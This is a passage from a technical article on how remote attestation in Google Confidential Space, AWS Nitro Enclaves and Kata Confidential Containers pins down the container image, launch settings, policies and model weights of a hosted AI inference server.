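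Pey and colleagues found no major vulnerabilities in the design or implementation. Three consultants spent 34 working days on the review in May and June 2025 and reported seven low-risk issues and five informational ones. They read the launcher's source code but tested the attestation services only through their interaction with a running machine. The review covered Intel TDX, so its findings apply less to AMD SEV, where the evidence depends on Google's vTPM.

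### Reading the container claims

An attestation token has a header that names the signing algorithm, a body that contains the claims, and a signature. Google Cloud publishes a decoded sample from a machine running the web server nginx. Its `container` group includes these values:

```
image_reference   docker.io/library/nginx:latest
image_digest      sha256:67682bda…
image_id          sha256:fffffc90…
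restart_policy    Never
```

The law firm can require one exact image by checking the `image_digest` claim, which fixes the image's files and default settings. If the author publishes the image for several processor types, the firm should do a test launch to find out whether the token reports the digest of the manifest or of the index.

`image_id` covers the same files and defaults but uses hashes of the uncompressed layers, so it doesn't depend on how the author's tools compressed them. If the firm rebuilds the server from source and its tools compress the layers differently, its image digest will differ from the author's, but the image ID can still match.

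`image_reference` is the address from which the launcher downloaded the image. In the sample it ends in `latest`, a tag that the repository's owner can move to another image. Suppose the firm approves `inference-server:latest` on Monday, and on Tuesday the small company replaces it with a version that saves prompts, under the same tag. A machine started after that will report the same `image_reference` but a different `image_digest`. If the firm checks only the reference, it will send its contracts to the version that saves prompts.

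The reference shows which repository the image came from, so it can still be useful to a firm that trusts the repository's owner to publish only reviewed images. The firm's security then depends on who can upload to that repository, which no measurement covers. If the reference ends in a digest instead of a tag, it identifies the exact image, but `image_digest` already provides that information.

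The remaining claims describe how the container started. `args` is the full start command, including the program's path. In the sample, it is `/customnonce` followed by the usual nginx command. The standard nginx image doesn't start with `/customnonce`, so Google probably edited the sample or used a modified image.

`env` lists environment variables, apparently including the image's defaults. Google's definition mentions only variables explicitly passed to the container, but the sample includes `NGINX_VERSION` and `PATH`, which normally come from the image. This is consistent with the source code documentation on pkg.go.dev, according to which the operator's overrides should be a subset of the variables in the main list. The law firm can therefore expect to see `LOG_PROMPTS` whether its value comes from the image or from the operator. The separate override claims show which values the operator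 supplied.

`restart_policy` can be `Never` (the default), `OnFailure` or `Always`. Other parts of the token identify the virtual machine, its project and its zone, much as PCR3 and PCR4 identify a Nitro enclave's parent instance. The token also covers the GPU if there is one.

### Image signatures

A firm that checks `image_digest` has to update its policy with every release of the server. Since November 2023, Confidential Space has also supported signed container images. The image's author signs a short document naming the image's digest and stores the signature in a repository. The launcher fetches the signature and, as Google Cloud's API shows, can send it to the attestation service for verification.

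Each entry in `image_signatures` has three fields. `key_id` is the SHA-256 fingerprint of the signer's public key, `signature` is the signature itself, and `signature_algorithm` is one of three standard methods. The sample token contains three signatures, each made with a different key.

The launcher has no event type for signatures, so PCR 13 doesn't cover them. The operator still can't forge one, because a valid signature requires the author's private key and applies only to the digest it names. The operator could stop the launcher from fetching a signature, but then the claim would be missing and a firm that requires it would refuse to send data. Signatures can also be missing without operator interference. In May 2024, Google Cloud fixed a bug in which credentials expired after an hour and the launcher could no longer fetch signatures.

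Anyone can sign an image with their own key, so a signature shows the author's approval only if `key_id` matches a fingerprint the firm got from the author. Even then, it shows only that the author approved the image at some point. An old release with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, and the operator can choose to run it. Nitro's PCR8 has the same limitation.

### One hash or named fields

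If the small company turns on logging in a Nitro enclave, the firm sees only unfamiliar PCR values. In Confidential Space, `image_digest` stays the same and `env` shows `LOG_PROMPTS` set to 1.

The named fields also make updates easier. A new kernel changes a Nitro enclave's PCR0, so the firm needs a new expected value. When Google releases a new Confidential Space image, `swversion` changes, but a policy based on `image_digest` still works.

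In return, the firm has to rely more on Google's judgement. The sample token contains neither PCR values nor event logs, so the firm can't replay the logs itself from the token alone. It also can't see which kernel or root file system booted, only that Google approved version 240500. With Nitro, the firm can compare the kernel's measurement with one it computed itself, although AWS's prebuilt kernel is hard to reproduce from source.

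On Intel TDX machines, a customer can use Intel Trust Authority as the verifier instead. Google announced this support in its release notes for image 260500 in May 2026. Intel's service checks the hardware evidence and signs the token. In the setup that Pey and colleagues reviewed, it checked the measurements against reference values and policies that Google had signed. Intel can detect a false quote, but it still depends on Google to specify which operating system images are good.

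Named fields also leave more room for mistakes in the firm's policy. On Nitro, a firm that checks PCR0 also checks every environment variable in the image file. In Confidential Space, a firm that checks the Google image and `image_digest` but forgets `env` will accept the server with `LOG_PROMPTS=1`, even though the token contains that value.

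## Which launch settings can the operator change, and does the evidence show it?

If the small company launches the reviewed server in Confidential Space with `LOG_PROMPTS=1`, the launcher passes that value to the container only if the image's author has allowed operators to set the variable. Nitro Enclaves has no launch setting for environment variables, so the law firm has less to check.

### Nitro's launch options

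The operator starts a Nitro enclave from the parent instance with the command `nitro-cli run-enclave`. AWS's *nitro-cli run-enclave* lists the options, which the operator can type or put in a JSON file:

| Option | What it sets | Effect on the PCRs |
|---|---|---|
| `--eif-path` | The image file to boot | PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 depend on this file |
| `--memory` | Memory in MiB, at least 64 | None |
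| `--cpu-count` or `--cpu-ids` | How many virtual processors to use, or which ones | None |
| `--enclave-cid` | The enclave's context ID | None |
| `--enclave-name` | A name for use in other commands | None |
| `--debug-mode` | Access to the enclave's console | Every PCR is zero |
| `--attach-console` | Opens the console as soon as the enclave starts | Every PCR is zero |

The start command and environment variables are in the EIF's `.cmd` and `.env` files, which PCR0 and PCR2 cover. None of these options sets either one.

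If the parent instance has four virtual processors and uses multithreading, the enclave can have at most two, because the operator must leave two for the parent. No PCR records the enclave's processors or memory, so the firm can't tell from the PCRs whether the server has 16 GiB of memory or 160. The operator can't add code by changing these settings but can affect how the existing code runs. For example, a server with too little memory might crash on a long contract. An author who needs a minimum amount of memory can make the server check at startup and exit if there is too little. That check is part of the EIF, so PCR0 covers it.

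The context ID is the enclave's address on its local connection to the parent. The operator can choose any number from 4 upwards or accept a random one. The ID matters only to programs that need to reach the enclave.

In debug mode, the operator can read the enclave's console, where the kernel and the server print messages. The operator can't type commands there, but would see any prompts the server prints. According to AWS, attaching the console at launch also sets the PCRs to zero, presumably because the console is available only in debug mode.

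Every debug enclave therefore has the same PCR values, whatever software it runs. A policy that lists zeros copied from a test enclave would accept any program in debug mode. This could easily happen by accident, because AWS's sample configuration file sets `debug_mode` to true. AWS warns that attestation documents from debug enclaves can't be used for cryptographic attestation, but a firm that writes its own checking code has to reject them itself.

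### Metadata variables and the labels that limit them

The next table lists the operator's main settings in Confidential Space, the labels that limit them, and the token claims that report them. The settings come from Google Cloud's *Workload metadata variables*, and the labels come from its *Launch policies*. The table omits the prefix `tee.launch_policy.` from each label's name.

| Metadata variable | What the operator can do | Label and default | Claim |
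|---|---|---|---|
| `tee-cmd` | Replace the image's `CMD` | `allow_cmd_override`: false | `cmd_override`, `args` |
| `tee-env-NAME` | Set the environment variable `NAME` | `allow_env_override`: no names | `env_override`, `env` |
| `tee-monitoring-memory-enable` | Collect figures on memory use | `monitoring_memory_allow`: debug images only | `monitoring_enabled` |
| `tee-container-log-redirect` | Read the container's output | `log_redirect`: debug images only | None |
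| `tee-added-capabilities` | Give the container extra system privileges | `allow_capabilities`: false | None |
| `tee-cgroup-ns` | Give the container access to resource controls | `allow_cgroups`: false | None |
| `tee-mount` | Add temporary file systems | `allow_mount_destinations`: no directories | None |
| `tee-nonroot-container` | Run the container without root privileges | `nonroot_container`: operator decides | None |
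| `tee-dev-shm-size-kb` | Set the size of shared memory | No label | None |
| `tee-restart-policy` | Restart the container when it stops | No label | `restart_policy` |

Google Cloud doesn't state a default for the list of mount directories, but presumably none are permitted if the label is missing. It does explicitly state that an environment variable won't be set unless the author has listed its name.

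GoDoc's *spec*, the documentation for an early version of the launcher's code, shows how the launcher applies the labels. One function reads them from the image and turns them into a policy, and another, `Verify`, compares the operator's settings with that policy and returns an error at the first violation. The launch most likely fails then, although Google Cloud's wording about environment variables could also mean that the launcher drops the forbidden value and continues the launch. Either way, the container doesn't run with `LOG_PROMPTS=1` unless the image's author has allowed it.

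The check also protects against some attackers other than the operator. Pey and colleagues consider an attacker who compromises the metadata server and sends the machine malicious settings. The launcher compares the settings it receives with the labels, so this attacker could use only those that the author left open to the operator.

### Why the image digest also fixes the labels

Suppose the reviewed image has no `allow_env_override` label, and the small company builds a copy that adds only this label, set to `LOG_PROMPTS`. The launcher will accept the copy and start it with logging on. But the image digest covers labels, so the copy has a different digest. If the firm requires the reviewed image's digest, it will refuse to send its contracts.

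By checking one digest, the firm therefore also fixes the limits on the operator. The token has no claim for the labels that set those limits, but the firm can find them by downloading the image by its digest and reading the configuration file. This is safer than reading the author's build instructions, because an image inherits labels from the image it builds on, so an author could permit command overrides without writing the label.

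A firm that relies on the author's signature instead of a digest has less control, because an old signed release may have looser labels.

### Settings the launcher refuses by default

On a production image, the launcher does not by default let the operator change the command or environment variables, redirect logs, monitor memory, add capabilities, give access to resource controls, or mount file systems. The workload author has to opt in to each.

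An operator with permission to replace the command can use `tee-cmd` to replace the image's `CMD` setting. If `CMD` names the program, the operator can start any program in the image, including a shell if it has one. If the image names its program in `ENTRYPOINT` and uses `CMD` only for arguments, the operator can change only the arguments. That can still be dangerous, because many servers accept arguments that turn on logging or load another model.

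Log redirection sends a copy of all the container's output to Cloud Logging, the serial console or both. Even with `LOG_PROMPTS` set to 0, a server could print part of a prompt in an error message, and the small company could then read it. The `log_redirect` label can be `debugonly`, `always` or `never`. An author who chooses `always` to make troubleshooting easier must ensure the server never prints customers' data.

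Linux divides the powers of the root user into capabilities. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, for instance, lets a process mount file systems, among many other things. Adding a capability doesn't change the reviewed code, but it helps an attacker who takes control of that code. The small company could add `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, send its own server a malformed request that exploits a bug, and use the capability to try to break out of the container. The launcher runs in the same virtual machine, so an escape could make later evidence unreliable.

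The cgroup setting gives the container access to a part of the kernel that divides memory and processor time among processes. This helps programs that start and limit other programs, but most inference servers don't need it.

The operator can't use `tee-mount` to attach a disk containing their own files, because Google allows only tmpfs, a temporary in-memory file system that starts out empty. However, mounting tmpfs over a directory hides the files already there. If the server reads its privacy settings from `/etc/inference` and uses other values when they are missing, a mount there could change what the server does. The author should permit mounts only on directories for temporary files, such as `/tmp`.

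### Settings that appear in the token

Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* shows how a relying party can test the override claims in an access policy. These two conditions accept a machine only if the operator has changed neither the command nor any environment variable:

```
size(assertion.submods.container.cmd_override) == 0
size(assertion.submods.container.env_override) == 0
```

If the firm already requires a digest whose labels forbid both kinds of override, these conditions add little. They are more useful when the firm accepts any signed release and doesn't want to inspect the labels of each one.

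Memory monitoring reports how many bytes the virtual machine is using. This might reveal roughly when a server is busy, though less so if the server reserves all its memory in advance. If an author permits monitoring, the firm can read `monitoring_enabled` to check whether the operator has turned it on. Google added CPU monitoring to the image in January 2025, but its documentation lists neither a metadata variable nor a claim for it.

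The operator can set the restart policy, which no label restricts, and the token records the choice. Restarting a crashed inference server is usually harmless, but a cautious firm might still require `Never`, because an attacker whose exploit crashes the server could otherwise try again after each restart.

Other variables without labels also affect the token's contents. The operator can name service accounts, which are the identities programs use on Google Cloud, and the token lists those that Google has validated. If the operator supplies an API key for Intel Trust Authority, the firm can tell from the signature that Intel's service issued the token.

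### Settings without a claim

Google Cloud's May 2026 documentation lists no claims for added capabilities, cgroup access, mounts, shared-memory size or log redirection. The launcher's event log probably omits them too. pkg.go.dev's *coscel* (2024) lists the event types as of December 2024, with none for mounts or shared-memory size, although Google had already introduced both settings. The 2025 list has no event types for capabilities or cgroups either.

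This evidence isn't conclusive, because a later version of the launcher could record more. Google introduced memory monitoring in December 2023, and ten weeks later it added a claim that lets relying parties check for it. A firm that cares about one of these settings can start two test machines that differ only in that setting and compare their tokens.

If the token doesn't report a setting, the firm has to rely on the container image's label. If the reviewed image leaves `allow_capabilities` at its default of false, a matching `image_digest` and a genuine production Confidential Space image show that the operator hasn't added any capabilities, because the launcher would have refused them. If the label is set to true, the token looks the same whether the operator added `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` or nothing, so the firm should assume the operator added it.

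No label restricts the size of `/dev/shm`, a memory area that processes use to exchange data, and no token claim reports it. The operator can make this area so small that some programs fail, but can't use it to change their code. The token also doesn't report how much memory or how many processors the virtual machine has, and Nitro Enclaves doesn't report these either.

Non-root mode runs the container as an ordinary user of the virtual machine, so an attacker who escapes from the container has fewer privileges. It is a recent addition that the May 2026 edition of Google Cloud's *Workload metadata variables* didn't yet include. The mode is off by default, but an author can set the `nonroot_container` label to `nonrootonly`, which requires the operator to turn it on.

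The `nonrootonly` label could fail on an older Google image. According to GoDoc, the early launcher ignored labels it didn't recognise. This is harmless for most labels, because they restrict what the operator can add, and a launcher that predates a setting can't apply it anyway. But `nonrootonly` requires an extra protection, so a launcher that still ignores unrecognised labels and predates non-root mode would run the container as root. A firm that depends on this label should therefore use `swversion` to require a Google image recent enough to support it.

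### Debug images

The operator also chooses between Google's production and debug images. Google Cloud lists no label that lets an author forbid the debug image, so the operator can run the reviewed container on a machine where it has root access. According to Google Cloud, that machine keeps running after the workload finishes. The debug image also permits log redirection and memory monitoring by default. Setting the labels for these two features to `never` turns them off but offers little protection, since somebody with root access can read the machine's memory directly.

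The reviewed container has the same `image_digest` on debug and production images. The difference appears in `dbgstat` and in the support attributes, a list of words such as `STABLE` that Google attaches only to production images. A policy that checks neither will accept a debug machine. Nitro is safer here because its debug mode replaces the values that the firm is checking.

Google's list of claims gives the debug value of `dbgstat` as `enabled`, but its list of assertions gives it as `enable`. A policy that rejects only one spelling might let debug machines through. Requiring the production value, `disabled-since-boot`, avoids this problem because both lists spell it the same way.

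### One permitted override

Suppose the author wants operators to choose which of two models the inference server loads. The image's build instructions contain these lines:

```
ENV MODEL_NAME="legal-small"
ENV LOG_PROMPTS="0"
LABEL "tee.launch_policy.allow_env_override"="MODEL_NAME"
```

The server loads `legal-small` by default, and the label lets the operator change `MODEL_NAME` but not `LOG_PROMPTS`. The small company wants the larger model, so it adds this metadata variable when it creates the machine:

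```
tee-env-MODEL_NAME=legal-large
```

The launcher finds `MODEL_NAME` in the label, records the override and starts the container. The token then contains these claims, with the image's other variables left out:

```
"env":          {"LOG_PROMPTS": "0", "MODEL_NAME": "legal-large"}
"env_override": {"MODEL_NAME": "legal-large"}
```

The law firm has agreed to the larger model and will accept nothing else. Its policy has four conditions, all of which must hold (the digest is shortened here):

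```
assertion.swname == "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE" &&
"STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes &&
assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:4c1f…" &&
assertion.submods.container.env.MODEL_NAME == "legal-large"
```

The following table shows what happens if the small company tries something else:

| What the company does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sets `MODEL_NAME` to `other-model` | The server starts, but the condition on `MODEL_NAME` fails |
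| Doesn't set `MODEL_NAME` | The server starts with `legal-small`, and the same condition fails |
| Sets `LOG_PROMPTS` to 1 | The launcher doesn't allow the change |
| Adds `LOG_PROMPTS` to the label and rebuilds the image | The condition on `image_digest` fails |
| Boots the debug image | The condition on `STABLE` fails |

The policy tests `MODEL_NAME` in `env` instead of `env_override` because the firm cares which model the server loads, not who chose it. If a later release makes `legal-large` the default, the operator won't need to override anything. The firm would have to update the digest but could keep the condition on the model. Google's documentation also gives an example that compares all of `env` with an expected list. That works only if the firm lists every variable, apparently including defaults such as `PATH`.

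The firm needs the last condition because the `allow_env_override` label restricts which variables the company can set, but not their values. With the label alone, the company could set `MODEL_NAME` to anything. Some servers accept a web address as a model name and may run code that comes with the model, so the company could use this variable to choose what code runs. The author can reduce this risk by making the server reject every model name except the two it supports. Even then, the claim shows only the name the server received, not which weights it loaded.

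Nitro has no equivalent of this label. The author could build two EIFs, one for each model, and give the firm the PCR values of the EIF it wants. Or the server could get the model's name from the parent instance after it starts. The operator could then switch models without a new EIF, but PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 would be the same for either model.

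## How do Kata-based Confidential Containers fix what a pod runs?

The launcher in Confidential Space reads the operator's settings once and starts one container, but in Confidential Containers the host keeps sending instructions for as long as the virtual machine runs. If the small company moves its inference server to a Kubernetes cluster, the host can request a container with `LOG_PROMPTS=1` at any time. The Kata agent, a program inside the virtual machine, checks each request against a policy. The signed evidence includes a hash of the document that contains this policy.

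### Containers that arrive after boot

The processor encrypts the memory of each pod's virtual machine so that the host can't read it. *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (Kulke, 2025) describes how containers are created inside that virtual machine. Kubernetes sends the pod's specification to a host in the cluster, where containerd, a program that manages containers, passes instructions to the Kata shim. The shim forwards requests to the Kata agent, which creates the containers. Kubernetes, containerd and the shim are outside the virtual machine, and Confidential Containers treats them all as untrusted.

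The processor measures the guest's firmware, kernel and bundled programs, including the agent, as the guest loads. Every pod can use the same guest, so the launch measurement is the same whether the agent later starts the reviewed server or one that saves prompts. Red Hat, which sells the Kubernetes product OpenShift, gives two reasons for leaving container images out of the measurement. Hashing an image of several gigabytes would delay the pod's start, and loading the containers with the guest would require a separate virtual machine image for each pod. Nitro Enclaves does use a separate image, the EIF, for each application.

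A report signed later, once the containers are running, wouldn't be enough either. *Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023), which presents a Microsoft design that underlies confidential containers on Azure Container Instances, describes the problem. The host starts the expected containers, so the report is accurate when the processor signs it. After an outside service has checked the report and released its secrets, the host loads another container that opens the pod to attack.

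Confidential Containers puts rules inside the guest, and the agent enforces them. Kulke considers the alternative of logging every request to the agent, much as Confidential Space logs its launch, but some processors have no registers that software can extend after launch. Kubernetes also changes pod specifications, for example by adding environment variables, so a verifier can't predict every log entry.

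### The agent policy

The agent policy is a text file in Rego, a language for writing access rules. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* gives an example that permits only one nginx image. Adapted to the law firm's server and shortened, it looks like this:

```
default CreateContainerRequest := false
default ExecProcessRequest := false

CreateContainerRequest if {
    some storage in input.storages
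    storage.source == "example.com/inference-server@sha256:4c1f…"
}
```

The first line blocks all new containers by default, and the last four lines allow the reviewed image. The second line stops anyone from running extra commands in a container, which Kubernetes administrators normally do with `kubectl exec`.

The rule in the project's example checks only the image, although the documentation calls the example restrictive. The host could request the reviewed image with `LOG_PROMPTS=1` or a different start command, and the agent would allow the request.

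A tool called `genpolicy` writes more thorough policies from a pod's definition, and the project recommends it for real workloads. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* describes a similar generator in Contrast, the company's product for running confidential pods. The generator records each image's digest and works out the permitted arguments and environment variables from the image and the pod's definition. The resulting policy rejects `LOG_PROMPTS=1` because the definition sets it to 0. It also blocks extra processes and any data sent to a container's standard input.

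Generated policies still need some flexibility because Kubernetes adds its own environment variables. Kulke suggests allowing names that match a pattern such as `SERVICE_*`. If an inference server read its logging setting from a variable with such a name, the policy would not stop someone from changing that setting.

The launch policy labels in Confidential Space serve a similar purpose but control fewer actions. Johnson and colleagues list 17 kinds of action for a policy to control, from mounting a disk to reading a container's logs. In tests with Nvidia's Triton inference server, AMD's memory protection had an overhead of 26%, and checking actions against the policy added about 1%.

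### How the evidence pins the policy

The policy travels in initdata, a configuration document that also holds the addresses of the services the guest contacts for attestation and secrets. Contrast binds this document to the hardware evidence as follows:

1. The workload's owner generates the policy, puts it in initdata and attaches the document to the pod's definition.
2. The Kata runtime on the host computes the document's SHA-256 hash. It gives the hash to the processor when it creates the virtual machine.
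3. The processor stores the hash in a field that it includes in every signed report. AMD calls this field HOSTDATA, and Intel calls it MRCONFIGID.
4. A program in the guest hashes the initdata it received and compares the result with the field. If they match, it hands the policy to the agent.
5. The agent checks every later request against the policy.
6. The relying party checks the signed report, including the launch measurement, and compares the field with the hash it expects.

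Contrast uses a service called the Coordinator for the last step. It holds a list of permitted initdata documents and issues certificates only to pods whose hash matches one of them. The law firm can check the Coordinator and its list instead of every pod.

Suppose the law firm has reviewed a strict policy and computed the hash of the initdata that contains it. The host has several ways to try to turn logging on:

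| What the host does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sends the reviewed initdata, then requests `LOG_PROMPTS=1` | The agent refuses the request |
| Sends a looser policy but gives the processor the reviewed hash | The guest finds the mismatch, and the pod doesn't start |
| Sends a looser policy and gives the processor its real hash | The server starts with logging on, but the report has the wrong hash |
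| Boots a modified guest that skips the comparison | The launch measurement changes |

The last row shows why the hash isn't enough by itself. The host chooses the HOSTDATA value, and the processor doesn't interpret it. The value is evidence of the policy only if the launch measurement matches a guest that checks the policy against it.

Some virtual machines give the guest a vTPM instead of direct access to these fields. There, the guest extends PCR 8 with the initdata hash after launch. Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on Azure* shows how to compute the expected value:

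```
PCR 8 = H(0^32 || H(initdata))
```

Here H is SHA-256 and 0^32 is 32 zero bytes. This register is unrelated to Nitro's PCR8, which identifies a signing certificate.

The initdata hash is as opaque as a Nitro PCR, but the firm can read the document that was hashed. The project's attestation service can also copy verified initdata into its token for other services to check. However, anyone with permission to read the pod's definition can also read the policy, which Edgeless Systems warns may contain passwords if the pod gets environment variables from Kubernetes Secrets.

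With a strict policy in initdata, the firm can rule out any image or environment variable the policy doesn't allow. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* that a verifier using Confidential Containers can confirm that a trusted kernel is running but not which images and environment variables a pod has. They are right about the launch measurement and about any pod with a permissive policy. Their own system puts a hash of the pod's specification in the signed report.

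The hash still doesn't show what is running. It is fixed before the first container starts, so it shows which requests the agent would accept, but not which ones the host has made.

### Red Hat's default policies

A permissive policy lets the agent accept almost any request, so the small company could open a shell in the server's container and read the law firm's prompts. Memory encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would carry out the company's request from inside the protected machine.

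Red Hat has changed the default policy in OpenShift sandboxed containers more than once. The *Release notes* for version 1.9 describe a policy that turned off extra commands and log access. An administrator could replace this policy through a pod annotation, but attestation didn't cover the replacement. The same version introduced initdata, which attestation does cover.

The version 1.10 documentation describes the default as permissive and tells customers not to use it in production. At a minimum, they must disable `ExecProcessRequest`, the request behind `oc exec`, OpenShift's version of `kubectl exec`.

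The sample policy on the same page does not follow that advice. It allows 35 of the 36 requests it lists, including `ExecProcessRequest`, and blocks only the one that reads a container's output. It also allows `SetPolicyRequest`, which lets the host give the agent a new policy. A host could apparently use this to replace the policy after launch without changing the initdata hash. Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo*, a task for that release, had called for a sample that blocked all three of these requests.

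Version 1.11 introduced a "secure by default" policy that blocks both `oc exec` and `oc logs`. Customers who need them for debugging can override the policy for a particular pod. According to Red Hat's *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments*, the old default made it too easy to leave `oc exec` enabled in production by accident.

Red Hat's *Configure*, in the version 1.12 documentation, warns about a "default permissive" policy. The warning is probably left over from an earlier version, because the same chapter mentions a built-in policy that disables commands and logs.

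Even the secure default doesn't require a particular inference server image, because it has to work for every customer's pods and so can't list one image's digest. The sample policy for version 1.12 also leaves the image open. It blocks extra commands, log access and policy changes but allows `CreateContainerRequest` without conditions, so the host can start any image with any settings.

Image signatures could limit which images a pod can run, but Red Hat's *New features and enhancements* reports that version 1.11, the release that tightened the agent policy, turned signature checking off by default. Previously, pods failed to start if the customer hadn't written a signature policy.

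The law firm therefore can't rely on a vendor's default policy, even if its name suggests it is secure. It must generate a policy for this particular server and check that policy's hash in the evidence. This now matters for production AI systems, because Red Hat fully supports confidential containers with GPUs on customers' own hardware as of version 1.13.

### Blind spots in a strict policy

Edgeless Systems lists three things that Contrast's generated policies don't control as of version 1.26:

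- The host can start a pod's containers in any order or leave some out.
- It can leave out environment variables that were present when the generator wrote the policy.
- It can change the contents of volumes, which are directories that Kubernetes attaches to a container, because the policy checks only the container's root volume.

Suppose the small company's pod has two containers: the inference server and a proxy that removes clients' names from prompts before passing them on. The host could start only the server and send the prompts straight to it, and the initdata hash would still be correct.

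This problem comes mainly from Kubernetes' design. The host starts each container with a separate request, and a policy that can only accept or refuse requests can't make the host send one.

Kata's implementation can't enforce the order in which containers start because, according to Edgeless Systems, its policy engine doesn't keep state between requests. Parma's policies are also written in Rego, but they can store information between requests. Johnson and colleagues use this to stop the host from mounting two disks at the same path. A stateful policy could also block the server from starting until the proxy had started, which would prevent the attack on the two-container pod.

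Failing to detect missing environment variables also seems to be a limitation of the implementation, although Edgeless Systems groups it with missing containers. A request to create a container includes its environment variables, so a policy could require `LOG_PROMPTS=0`, but Contrast checks only for variables that shouldn't be there. Defaults in the image can apparently be left out too, because the generator also treats them as permitted variables. If the server logs prompts whenever `LOG_PROMPTS` is missing, the host can turn logging on by leaving the variable out.

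Volumes go unchecked for both reasons. Kubernetes keeps configuration files in objects called ConfigMaps, separate from the image, so that administrators can change settings without rebuilding it. The host delivers these files to the pod. If the server reads its logging setting from such a file, the host can edit the file without violating the policy. A policy could list a hash for each file, and Parma already does something similar for image layers, which the guest mounts only if their dm-verity root hashes are in the policy. But every change to a setting would then require a new policy and a new initdata hash.

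All three blind spots remain. Edgeless Systems listed the same ones for Contrast 1.6, and in 2025 Kulke described stateful policies as work in progress. However, the way the policy reaches the guest has changed. In version 1.6, the host sent the policy to the agent after boot, and HOSTDATA held the hash of the policy alone. HOSTDATA now holds the hash of the whole initdata document.

The developer of a single inference server can avoid most of these problems. A pod with one container has no order to enforce. The server can treat a missing `LOG_PROMPTS` as 0 or refuse to start without it, and the developer can put its settings in the image instead of a ConfigMap. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Confidential Containers, describes sealed secrets for passwords and keys. The pod's definition contains only a reference to the secret, and the application gets the secret itself after attestation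 succeeds.

### Flaws in the policy checks

Three security flaws reported in 2026 let hosts get around policies that should have stopped them.

OSV's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) describes a mistake in the rules for copying files into the guest. A host could use symbolic links, which redirect one file path to another, to write anywhere in the workload's image. It could replace the inference server's program even though the policy had approved the image's digest. The flaw affected Kata versions 3.4.0 to 3.28.0, and version 3.29.0 fixed it.

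In August, Huber (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-77176* that policies from `genpolicy` checked mounts and storage too loosely, so a malicious host could mount files of its choice over sensitive locations in the guest. The developers had written a fix and planned to include it in Kata 4.1.0.

The third flaw was less serious. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-64676*, developers added two requests to the agent for an optional memory-management feature and forgot to connect them to the policy check. A host could make these requests regardless of the policy, but could not use them to read memory or run code. Kulke had warned of this kind of mistake. Kata also serves customers who don't need confidentiality, so a change made for them can create a vulnerability in Confidential Containers.

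Updating Kata may not be enough to fix the flaw Huber reported. `genpolicy` writes its rules into each policy, so an old policy probably keeps the loose rules even on a new guest. The author has to regenerate the policy, which changes the initdata hash. If the law firm still accepts the old hash, the host can keep using the flawed policy.

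## Are the model weights and the GPU part of the measurement?

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They usually come in files separate from the inference server, so evidence that verifies which server is running doesn't necessarily verify which model it loaded. The small company could run the exact program the law firm reviewed but load a cheaper or doctored model.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights, which fill about 16 GB at two bytes each. A common compressed version uses roughly 4 bits for most weights and fills about 4.9 GB. Whoever builds the container image can include this file in it, or the server can download the file after starting, with or without checking its hash.

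| Where the weights come from | What PCR0 or the image digest proves about the model | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The image | The image contains exactly these weights | Change them only by changing PCR0 or the digest |
| A download, checked against a hash in the measured code | The server runs only weights with this hash | Withhold the file, so that the server doesn't start |
| An unchecked download | Nothing | Supply any model the server can load |

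### Weights inside the image

In Confidential Space, weights in the image are ordinary files in one of its layers, so the image digest covers them. If the author puts the weights in their own layer, the firm can compare the manifests of two releases and see that only the model changed. The launcher stores the image on an encrypted disk, so to include the weights, the operator mainly needs a larger disk.

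A Nitro enclave has no disk, so the weights take up memory from the start. AWS's *Nitro Enclaves CLI error codes* gives the size of the EIF as the enclave's minimum memory, but in practice the enclave needs more. The parent copies the EIF into the enclave's memory, and the kernel then unpacks the ramdisks into a file system that is also in memory. Memory briefly holds two copies of the 4.9 GB file, so the enclave needs at least 9.8 GB, or at least 32 GB for the 16 GB version. Linux normally frees the packed copy after booting, but a server that reads the whole file into its own buffers creates another.

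A user of AWS's help forum reported another obstacle in *Nitro Enclave can't be run when I have a file*. An enclave with a single file of about 4.9 GB in its image crashed at boot, although much larger images made of smaller files had worked. The log shows that `init` couldn't open the file of environment variables, which suggests that the kernel never finished unpacking the ramdisk archive. This is probably because Linux's ramdisk format records each file's size in eight hexadecimal digits, so every file has to be smaller than 4 GiB, or about 4.3 GB. Splitting the weights into several files should avoid the crash, and llama.cpp, an inference program that runs on ordinary processors, can load a model in pieces.

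Every change to the weights also changes the EIF's PCR0 and PCR2. If the small company retrains its model each week, the law firm needs new expected values each time, and it has to download the weights and rebuild the EIF to confirm them.

### How much memory an enclave can have

AWS sets no fixed maximum for an enclave's memory, but an enclave can't have more memory than its parent. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves*, the enclave's memory and processors must also all come from one NUMA node, a group of processor cores with the memory closest to them. Large servers often have two of these nodes.

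mdamgaard-biolib (2021), in *Maximum resources possible for allocation*, asked AWS's developers what this means for an r5.24xlarge, a machine with 96 virtual processors. Another user later found the answer by experiment. Reserving 367,572 MiB for enclaves worked, and reserving 397,572 MiB failed. The limit is therefore about half the machine's memory. On a small parent with a single node, an enclave can have nearly all of it.

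By this arithmetic, even a model with 70 billion weights would fit in the successful reservation of about 385 GB. At two bytes per weight, it would take up about 140 GB, or 280 GB while the enclave boots. Splitting a larger model across several enclaves is harder because, according to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, a parent can have up to four enclaves, but they can communicate only with the parent and not with one another.

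### Checking a downloaded file

To avoid the boot-time copy, the server can fetch the weights after it starts. The author puts the expected hash in the code:

```
expected = "9b1e…"
if sha256(weights) != expected:
    exit()
```

PCR0 or the image digest covers this code, including the value of `expected`. The parent instance can relay the download, and the file can come from an untrusted server, because the program exits if the file's hash doesn't match `expected`. The program hashes the file once per start, which takes about ten seconds for 4.9 GB at 500 MB per second.

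In Nitro, the author has to decide where to put the downloaded model weights. AWS mounts `/tmp` as an in-memory file system, which Linux limits by default to half the machine's memory. An author can raise the limit by recompiling `init` with a different setting, but doing so changes PCR0 and PCR1.

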